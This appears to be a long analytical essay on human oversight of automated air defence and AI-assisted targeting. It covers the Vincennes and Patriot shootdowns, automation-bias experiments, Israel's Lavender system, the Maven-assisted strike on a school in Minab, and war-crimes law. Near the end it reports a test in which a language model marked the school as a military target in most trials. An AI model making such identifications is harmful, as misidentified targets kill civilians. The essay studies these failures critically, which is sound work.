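One crew member kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats had a screen that showed it climbing, but he passed on the report without checking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers's own large display couldn't show height. Another officer jumped up and said it was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

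Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but held off because the aircraft was not emitting any radar signals. Nobody answered the ship's radio warnings. The airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb and with air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency. Rogers fired at about 10 miles, less than four minutes after he first heard of a possible threat.

Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously make the evidence fit it. One man was sure he had seen the aircraft at 7,800 feet. It passed that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

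These beliefs also shaped the first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor.

### Did a track number cause it?

A popular explanation for the crew's mistake is that the system renumbered the airliner. The Vincennes first labelled the airliner track 4474. A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The Vincennes's system matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, a British ship transmitted 4474 as the number of a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. On this account, someone on the Vincennes then asked about 4474 and got the wrong aircraft's height and speed.

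The tapes offer a little support for this. An operator selected the distant aircraft for five seconds, and its speed was 448 knots, very close to the 445 that a colleague remembered for the airliner. But the US Department of Defense investigators concluded that no track mix-up occurred on the link, because 4131 never referred to two aircraft at once. Someone could still have used the old number, since the tapes did not record what Rogers and his senior officers selected on their consoles. The renumbering may have contributed, but there is much better evidence that the false F-14 identification and the crew's failure to check the height did.

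### A machine that was right

The Vincennes case is awkward for both sides of the argument about automation. The ship's system tracked the airliner correctly, and people misread or ignored its data. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on that data. This is a problem for the argument that a person should be in the loop because people are less likely to shoot down an airliner.

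An automatic mode might not have saved the airliner either. Under the hypothetical rule in the earlier frigate example, the system would not have fired, because the airliner was flying far too high and too slowly. But officers who feared any aircraft from that airport that didn't answer calls might have written a rule to fire on them, and the system would then have fired. Crowe thought the false F-14 label made little difference. Without it, he wrote, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have treated it the same way. If he was right, the preset label had already largely determined how the crew would treat the aircraft. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, ordered a correction to the guidance behind that label.

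Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it had settled the matter. No one can test what Rogers would have decided without that report, so both views are guesses.

The crew of the Sides saw the same aircraft but weren't in a gunfight. Some called out that it was a commercial flight, and their captain judged it no threat. His reasons included its distance from his ship's path and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Both would have held even if the aircraft had been an F-14. He was calm enough to see that he didn't need to fire, even though he hadn't identified it.

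The investigators recommended showing height on the large displays, making the query zone follow the selected aircraft, and flying drones like airliners in live missile exercises. These changes would help people see information already in the system, but would help less when an officer trusts a colleague's spoken report over the display.

### The Tornado and the Hornet

On 22 March 2003, the crew of a Patriot missile battery made nearly the opposite mistake when they shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British findings.

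The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a jet descending towards its airfield matched them. The British inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. Narrower criteria might have prevented the misclassification from ever reaching an operator.

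The battery crew queried the aircraft and got no reply. This seemed to confirm that it was a missile, but the system had already used the missing reply to help classify it, so the crew were partly counting the same evidence twice. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault, probably in the power supply, that its aircrew could not see. The battery also could not try a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it.

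The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the Ministry, they were fully trained, but had been taught to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot was in, but the Ministry's statement that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" fits a mode in which a person had to act. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft. Both findings can be true, because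 the crew followed their army training, which had taught them to use their veto hardly ever.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Register reported that he was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, a false ballistic missile track appeared on the unit's screens, and an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without intending to fire yet. But the system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready. In other accounts, a person approved the shot. If Scharre is right, the officer thought there was still a decision to make, but the system needed no further human input to fire once the launchers were ready.

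The British recommendations mostly concerned aircraft and airspace, which Britain could change itself. They included a transponder check in the air after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure, and better coordination of flight routes. In a report summary of January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found Patriot's operating procedures largely automatic and called for more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training.

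Progress since then is hard to judge. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, argue that excess trust turned Patriot into a fully autonomous weapon in practice. They complain that the Army still rates Patriot units' readiness only by maintenance and equipment replacement. A unit could therefore report itself ready even if its operators approved everything the system showed them.

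### Two ways of teaching the same job

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compare how the Army trained Patriot crews with how the Navy trained Aegis crews. They describe Patriot as having a bias towards the system and Aegis as having a bias towards the human.

Patriot training relied heavily on drills, and the psychologist John Hawley criticised the Army for teaching crews fixed routines when they needed to learn to judge unusual situations. A junior officer often supervises a Patriot engagement from a small shelter, and may never have seen the software make a serious mistake. Aegis crews prepare their own doctrine statements, so at least some of them have argued about each threshold before the ship relies on it. On the Vincennes, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directed combat on his behalf, could authorise the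 use of weapons.

The Navy's method is probably better, because people who have set a rule have some idea when it will fail. But the comparison isn't controlled, since a cruiser has more people and more experienced officers than a Patriot battery, and its crew may have more time to consider an aircraft. The Vincennes also had Aegis, and its crew placed too much trust in one another rather than in the machine. A programme that only warns people about computers would not fix that.

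### Ten false alarms for one missile

When real targets are rare, an air defence system has the same problem as the tank detector in the town, and its supervisor has to deal with the false alarms. Suppose that one hostile missile and 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery. The software flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of aircraft. On average it will flag 0.99 missiles and 10 aircraft, so the share of alarms that are real is

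0.99 / (0.99 + 10) = 9%.

An operator who approves every alarm will attack about ten friendly aircraft for every real missile. To make even half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.1%.

In a mass attack, the same software with the same settings works very well. If 50 missiles arrive and only 10 friendly aircraft are nearby, it will flag on average 49.5 missiles and 0.1 aircraft, so 99.8% of its alarms will be real.

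The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks in the 2003 Iraq war, or more than 4,000 sorties for each attack. With so many flights and Patriot batteries, the board estimated that the system might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could kill someone. The Patriot crews used procedures suited to heavy missile attacks, although there were very few missile attacks in this war.

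A supervisor can improve these odds only by telling false alarms from real threats. The next table compares three hypothetical supervisors, each starting with the same 0.99 missiles and 10 aircraft.

| Supervisor | Missiles approved | Aircraft approved | Share of shots aimed at missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Looks again at the same display and approves 95% of both | 0.94 | 9.5 | 9% |
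| Has other information and approves 95% of missiles but only 10% of aircraft | 0.94 | 1 | 48% |

The operator in the middle row refuses one alarm in twenty. An auditor might take those refusals as proof that a human was in control, although they have no effect on accuracy. The operator in the last row prevents nine attacks on friendly aircraft but still approves about one such attack for every missile. An army that finds this unacceptable has to improve the classification as well as the supervision.

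### What experiments have found

Real crews do not know these rates, and many things besides arithmetic influence their decisions. Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, since the 1990s. They distinguish between missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it and taking a wrong action because the machine recommended it.

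In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

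Professionals also act on false automated warnings. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots generally shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there, much like the men on the Vincennes who remembered a descent.

In two experiments reported in a 2024 paper on decisions to kill, Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed more than 500 people a quick series of images and asked them whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually changed their answer, which made them less accurate. Because the robot's advice was worthless, this is strong evidence that people deferred to it, though the participants were members of the public and nobody was in danger.

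*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Kahn, is the largest of these studies. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course that tells operators how good a new system is might therefore replace healthy suspicion with overconfidence. But the study compared members of the public who differed in many ways, and it did not test a course on soldiers.

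In other experiments, people rejected good automated advice. In 2002 Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Many preferred to rely on their own answers even after learning that an automated aid made fewer mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make errors, even those who had also seen it beat a human forecaster, were less willing to use it than people who had not seen it perform.

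The two sets of results are fairly consistent. People who rarely see a machine fail stop checking it, while people who see it fail may stop trusting it altogether. A Patriot crew whose system is wrong ten times for every real missile could easily go from not checking the system to distrusting it, and then ignore the real missile. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore want trust to match the machine's real performance, which is more sensible than just telling operators to be sceptical.

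A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Instructions to be careful didn't prevent it. People also watched a machine less closely when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as operators in combat nearly always do.

These findings are hard to reconcile with a common principle of military design. British doctrine, quoted in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, would divide tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. But when a nearly reliable machine does everything else, the operator is left to watch it for hours in case it fails once, which people do poorly.

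### When a veto works

A veto has a chance of working if the operator has enough time to use it, information that the machine has not already used, practice at catching the machine's mistakes, and real freedom to refuse. For robotic wingmen, Hayhurst and colleagues want the operator to understand how the targeting system works, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions. These conditions are sound, but an operator could meet the first two and still have no time, or no permission, to refuse.

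A supervising operator needs enough time to learn something new. If the frigate's crew let one slow missile come closer before they intercept it, they gain 37 seconds. That could be enough for a pilot to answer a radio call or for an aircraft to change course, as the Tornado was about to do, but the frigate loses its chance of a second shot. Against one fast missile, the crew can do little more than approve the system's recommendation, so officers should treat switching on the automatic mode as the real decision.

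Information is independent only if it could show that the machine is wrong, as a call to the pilot of track 417 could. More data do not necessarily help the operator. The Vincennes had the data to show that the airliner was climbing, but they were not displayed where Rogers was looking. Hayhurst and colleagues worry that pilots won't be able to read everything their wingmen send to a 14-inch tablet, and suggest that pilots' brains could in future be connected to the aircraft. That might help pilots respond faster, but it would not tell them whether a wingman had identified the target correctly.

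Training has to include system failures. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey let some engineering students experience a faulty decision aid during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although some still followed a wrong diagnosis. If every alarm in an exercise represents a real missile, air defence crews learn that firing is always correct. Their exercises could instead include false tracks, as often as crews would expect to see them in the airspace they will defend.

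The freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to create. After the deaths on the USS Stark in 1987, new rules of engagement stressed that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. An operational order that applied to the Vincennes stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." US Department of Defense investigators listed the Stark among the influences on Rogers's decision. A captain in that position knows that the crew may die if he wrongly holds fire, whereas the people killed if he wrongly fires will be strangers.

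No rule can make wrongly refusing a shot feel the same as wrongly approving one, and it would be unfair to expect a 22-year-old lieutenant to weigh the two equally without help. Commanders can at least decide beforehand not to punish an operator who refuses a doubtful shot for good reasons, even if the target turns out to be real. They can also check whether crews believe them. If operators in exercises approve false tracks about as often as real ones, they are not using their veto, even if the manual gives them one.

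## Whether approving a machine-prepared target is a decision

An air defence crew may have only seconds to approve a shot. Staff who plan air strikes usually have hours or days, but they may have hundreds of targets to approve, and software may have drawn up the list. Such software is a decision-support system, which identifies, ranks or recommends targets or actions for a person to approve. If an aircraft then attacks a listed target with an ordinary guided bomb, the American directive on autonomy would not class the bomb as autonomous, because a person selected the target, even if they did so only by accepting an entry on the list.

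### From data to a line on a list

Most of these systems follow roughly the same steps. The software gathers data, such as drone video, satellite images, phone records and entries in older databases. The US military's main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 data inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried in the Los Angeles Times.

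The software then attaches each piece of data to a person or place. If a fighter gives his old phone to a cousin, the software may wrongly attribute the fighter's call records to the cousin.

The software then scores each possible target. A vehicle's score may reflect how closely its image matches a type of launcher, and a person's score may reflect how closely their contacts and movements resemble those of known fighters. Officers set a threshold, and every target that scores above it goes on the list. The software may also rank the list, suggest a weapon for each target and estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. A person then approves or rejects the result.

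Testing can show the effects of each threshold, but not which one is right. Suppose a city has 100,000 adults, 2,000 of them fighters, and the software scores everyone from 1 to 100.

| Threshold | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 98 | 9% |
| 60 | 1,600 | 980 | 38% |
| 40 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 72% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds 600 fighters and 882 civilians. An officer who does this accepts about three wrongly marked civilians for every two extra fighters, even if no one says so. Lowering it further to 40 adds about 13 civilians for each extra fighter. Readers can also mistake the scores for probabilities, but only about 40% of the people who score between 60 and 80 in this example are fighters.

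The right threshold depends on what happens to the people who score above it. A threshold of 40 might be sensible for choosing whom analysts should look into, but it would be indefensible for choosing whom to bomb. An army in a hurry could go from investigating people who score above 40 to bombing them without changing the threshold.

People also choose the examples the software learns from. If they label police officers and clerks who work for an armed group's government as fighters, the software will identify more police officers and clerks as fighters. The person who approves a target sees a high score but may know nothing about those labels.

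### The Gospel and Lavender

The best-known examples come from Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites and generates targets "almost automatically". The article quoted Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day.

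Lavender marks people, and Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as scoring residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of the investigation.

The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. The army gave broad approval to use the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% correct. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A second system, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked person entered his family home. The officers said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior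 commander.

If these figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Because the sample had 300 people, the true error rate could easily lie between 7% and 13%, or roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours. Twenty analysts working eight-hour days would need a day and a half for the shorter review and nearly four months for the longer one.

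These figures do not give a number of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the marked people the army attacked, and the civilian figures were reported limits rather than averages. If the error rate holds, about one in ten strikes on marked people would have been aimed at somebody who was not a militant. Checking that the target is a man would catch few of these errors, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men.

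The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and did not contain a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It said that analysts must independently verify each target and that commanders weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike separately. The Washington Times (2024) quoted an army spokesman who denied that anyone had automatically approved strikes expected to cause 15 to 20 casualties.

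Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice. A directive can require an independent check while a tired officer spends 20 seconds on it. The claim that the army uses no AI to identify operatives is harder to accept. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit had described using machine learning to find unknown members of Hamas. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes that the army doesn't seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

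The 20-second and 10% figures remain much less certain. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed sources, and Abraham's later interview with Democracy Now! repeats his findings rather than independently confirming them. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the evidence suggests the tools were meant to increase speed more than accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems. Six sources who agree on the main points are decent evidence of how some units worked early in the war, but weaker evidence about the whole army or the later months.

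If the 20-second account is accurate, the officer decided only to let the strike go ahead. The software had already classified the man as a militant, and the review was too short for the officer to test that classification.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, although planners had prepared those targets beforehand.

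The New Indian Express article *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven generated and ranked targets. Staff used to spend hours preparing proposed target lists, which included checking how the targets fit the operation's aims. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI helped staff get through large amounts of information and that people kept the final say over what to attack and when.

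The military also used language models. NDTV reports that Anthropic supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, but does not describe what the tools did there. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon by insisting that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon says its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". Having a person approve a list of targets in a few minutes satisfies both positions.

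The argument that time is short is much weaker here than for a ship under missile attack, because the US government chose when to start this war. If each of the first 1,000 targets had received two hours of one person's attention, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, which 25 Pentagon staff could have done in ten working days. Officials say that the administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a good reason to strike many targets at once, but it does not justify spending little time checking them.

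Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This gives little support to the claim that the speed was worth its risks, though a slower campaign might have done no better.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by Bloomberg's count. Iranian state media gave higher figures.

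As of early December, the Pentagon appeared not to have published its investigation, although The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Most of the details therefore come from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

They describe a problem that began years before the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with this label, and it was among the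 recommended targets for the first day.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is odd, because seven years before the strike the separate walls had already been visible for some time. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or it was not detailed enough for anyone to recognise the building as a school.

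Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though Bloomberg's sources could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. The software may well have worked as designed. A system that sorts records by importance can put a wrong record near the top without malfunctioning, because the sorting does not test whether records are true.

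Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a more critical account from CNN's sources. They said the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, but senior commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway. Two of the sources said this choice, made for "expediency", contributed directly to the strike on the school.

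These accounts can both be true, because staff can be warned that a record is old without learning that the site is now a school. But they suggest different remedies. Better warnings would help if staff trusted Maven to warn them and it did not. If commanders saw warnings and went ahead, another warning probably would not have changed much.

The Minab site also lacked a human check by Centcom's team for reducing civilian harm. The Pentagon had built up such teams, whose work included mapping where civilians were and proposing less dangerous ways to strike. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. If such a check takes half an hour, ten people can check 1,000 sites in a little over six working days, while one person needs about 12 weeks. Officials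 told Bloomberg it was unclear whether the check would have raised doubts about the school, though a reviewer who opened a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of raising them.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

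No public evidence shows that Maven or a language model chose the school without a person, or that a language model handled this target at all. It is not publicly known who gave the final approval, what that person saw on the screen, how long anyone spent reviewing the site, or whether the Minab record carried one of the warnings that CNN described. The evidence for the wrong label is good, because the satellite images are public and several news organisations reported the same error. The evidence that people relied too much on AI is weaker, because it rests on officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry.

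### Can software weigh lives against advantage?

Suppose the label had been correct and the software had also reported, with 87% confidence, that the expected harm was proportionate. Some lawyers argue that a commander should give this output no weight, however often the software had agreed with human lawyers in tests.

These lawyers argue that the software's 87% is not a reason for or against the attack, because a learned program measures only how closely a new case matches patterns in earlier ones. The legal test is whether the expected harm is excessive for this attack, and the answer may depend on a fact that no earlier case contained, such as that the bridge will matter only until the enemy's column crosses it tonight. Civilian deaths and military advantage also have no common unit, so the law relies on what a reasonable commander would conclude. The judgement also involves valuing human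 life, which these lawyers think only a being that can live and die can do.

This argument is convincing about a program that gives verdicts, but commanders used numbers long before machine learning. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners needed the defense secretary's approval for strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The reported Israeli limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant, which the army denies, would be a much cruder use of a number. A person who applied that limit mechanically would judge no better than a program. So the argument is against settling proportionality by formula, whether a person or a program applies it.

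It also applies less clearly to software that provides facts. If the software estimates that between four and nine people are inside a house, the commander still does the weighing. Critics reply that the choice of facts influences the weighing. If a screen shows a precise score for the target's importance and a vague range for the number of people nearby, a commander may treat the score as more certain. Automation bias would strengthen this effect. That is a reason to design the screen carefully and show each item's age and reliability, rather than to withhold the information.

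Vestner (2024) argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that armed forces that adopt AI will have to turn qualitative judgements into quantities, because software needs exact parameters where the law has vague words. He thinks the law itself will probably become more precise as a result. Someone would have to write down a figure for what counts as "excessive", and lawyers could then examine and criticise it. But armies usually keep such figures secret, so the law could become more exact without outsiders being able to see how. Staff may also treat a written figure as a quota they are entitled to use up.

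### The case for better information

Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on their tools. A program that compares every proposed target with a public map, as some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, might have found the Minab school in seconds. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon likewise expects AI to corroborate data by comparing what several platforms have collected.

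After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Centcom has tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence.

Software is much safer when it checks proposed targets than when it picks them, because its mistakes do less harm. Suppose that ten of 1,000 proposed sites are wrong, and that a program catches eight of them but also raises false alarms about 5% of the others. It flags about 58 sites, which one person can recheck in under four working days at half an hour each. A false alarm therefore wastes half an hour, whereas a false alarm from the same program picking targets can kill everyone in a building.

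There is little evidence so far that targeting software has reduced harm in practice. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026), working with the monitoring group Airwars, found no such evidence for Project Maven, the programme from which the present system grew. A rise in deaths does not support the claim that the software makes war safer for civilians, although heavier fighting, rather than the software, could have caused the rise.

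One of his cases shows how more information can lead to more harm. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, who lost his right arm, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. His two friends died. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the software correctly detected the vehicle but gave no information about who was in it. Without the detection, the commander would probably not have attacked.

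Language models may also be poor checkers. In November 2026 the company Vals gave several of them recent satellite pictures of Minab and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model, although the pictures showed the wall between the school and the base. Anthropic called the results unacceptable. The test does not show that any of these models played a part in the strike. It also asked the models to find targets, and they might do better if asked whether a proposed target was a school, but anyone who plans to use them for such checks should test this first.

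### Outside the rules on weapons

The main proposals on autonomous weapons would not have applied to any of these strikes. The CCW's working characterization covers weapons that select and engage targets, and the American directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A Tomahawk missile flies to a place that people have given it. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the Minab strike as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the problem was in the target file, not the missile's autonomy. A treaty requiring human approval of every target would have permitted the strike, and so would Anthropic's condition.

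Iran wants all military AI brought under the United Nations, with every state taking part. Its envoy told the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that the United States had used Maven and Claude to identify and rank targets, according to Tehran Times' *The Silicon Valley kill chain* (2026). Iran is a party to the war and the newspaper is close to its government, so the claim about Claude needs better evidence. Researchers at CSIS also favour a broad scope, though for different reasons, and would treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system.

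The 2023 US political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed, expressly covers decision support, but its commitments are voluntary. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Governments that oppose wider rules reasonably object that it would be hard to decide where such rules should stop. Officers can choose targets with the help of a spreadsheet or an online map, and nobody wants a treaty to cover those tools. States would also resist inspections of their intelligence methods, and a badly written rule could discourage the automated checks that might have spared the school.

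A narrower rule could apply only to software that nominates particular people or places for attack. It could require armed forces to show the age of the records behind each nomination, name the person who approved it and log how long that person spent reviewing it. Investigators could check all three afterwards without learning how the software works. At Minab, such a rule would have shown whoever approved the strike how old the record was. But if CNN's sources are right, some commanders had seen warnings of that kind and approved the strikes anyway.

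## Who answers when a preset procedure goes wrong

Even with complete records of a strike, somebody has to decide whether anyone did wrong, which is hard when machines have applied several people's rules one after another. Suppose track 417 is again the civilian survey plane, with four people aboard. As before, the F-35's software labels it "hostile", and the frigate's guard passes on the label without the 87% figure behind it. This time the allied destroyer is in automatic mode, and one of its doctrine statements allows it to fire on the basis of such a label. It fires when the plane is 60 km away, about five minutes' flight, and kills all four people.

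Everyone followed the procedures, and nothing broke except the plane's transponder.

| Who | What they did | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on the destroyer | Watched the screen and let the shot go | The screen showed "hostile" |
| Captain of the destroyer | Approved the doctrine statement and switched on automatic mode | The ally's labels are sometimes wrong, but not how often |
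| Rule-writer in the frigate's country | Set the threshold at 85% | About one in eight aircraft with evidence like this is not hostile |
| Official who approved the guard | Approved the rule that deletes the figure | The figure could help an enemy learn about a secret sensor |
| Manufacturer of the F-35's software | Built it to the specification | Its error rates in tests |

The rule-writer did not know that an ally's ship would fire automatically on the label. The captain knew that, but had never heard of the one-in-eight figure. Nobody knew both facts, and either one alone looks fairly harmless.

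### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute of 1998 set up the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. Under Article 30 of the statute, unless another rule applies, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. They must have meant to do what they did, and either meant to cause the result or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If the crime depends on a circumstance, such as the victims being civilians, they must have known about it.

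Shooting down the survey plane could conceivably fall under two war crimes: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The captain meant to shoot down enemy aircraft and did not know that this one carried surveyors. Article 32 treats a mistake of fact as a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, as this one would. The operator has the same defence. Intent or knowledge would also be hard to show for the approving official, who was considering a sensor, and for the manufacturer's engineers, who were even further removed from the attack.

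There is more of a case against the officer who wrote the rule, because that officer knew some labels would be wrong. But a one-in-eight chance is only a risk, and Article 30 requires more than that. In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's judges read the article's words "will occur" as meaning virtual certainty. Knowingly running a serious risk, which many legal systems call recklessness, therefore does not meet the standard.

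A prosecutor might try adding the risks up. If the destroyer fires on 20 aircraft with evidence like this, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is not hostile is

1 − (7/8)^20 = 93%.

With 35 aircraft, the probability is about 99%, close to virtual certainty. The argument would probably still fail. Any long air campaign is almost certain to include a fatal mistake, and courts do not conclude from this that its commander meant to attack civilians. The prosecutor would have a much better case against a captain who learned that the statement kept hitting survey planes and left it switched on.

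A foreseeable malfunction fits the Rome Statute poorly. The officers can see that it may happen, so it is not pure bad luck, but they do not know that it will happen on any given day.

Other courts have been stricter. When the Yugoslav tribunal convicted General Stanislav Galić in 2003 over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, the trial judges held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. National military law often punishes negligence as well, but prosecutors seldom bring such charges for mistakes in combat. In October 2015 an American gunship crew mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime, on the grounds that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

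### The commander and the machine

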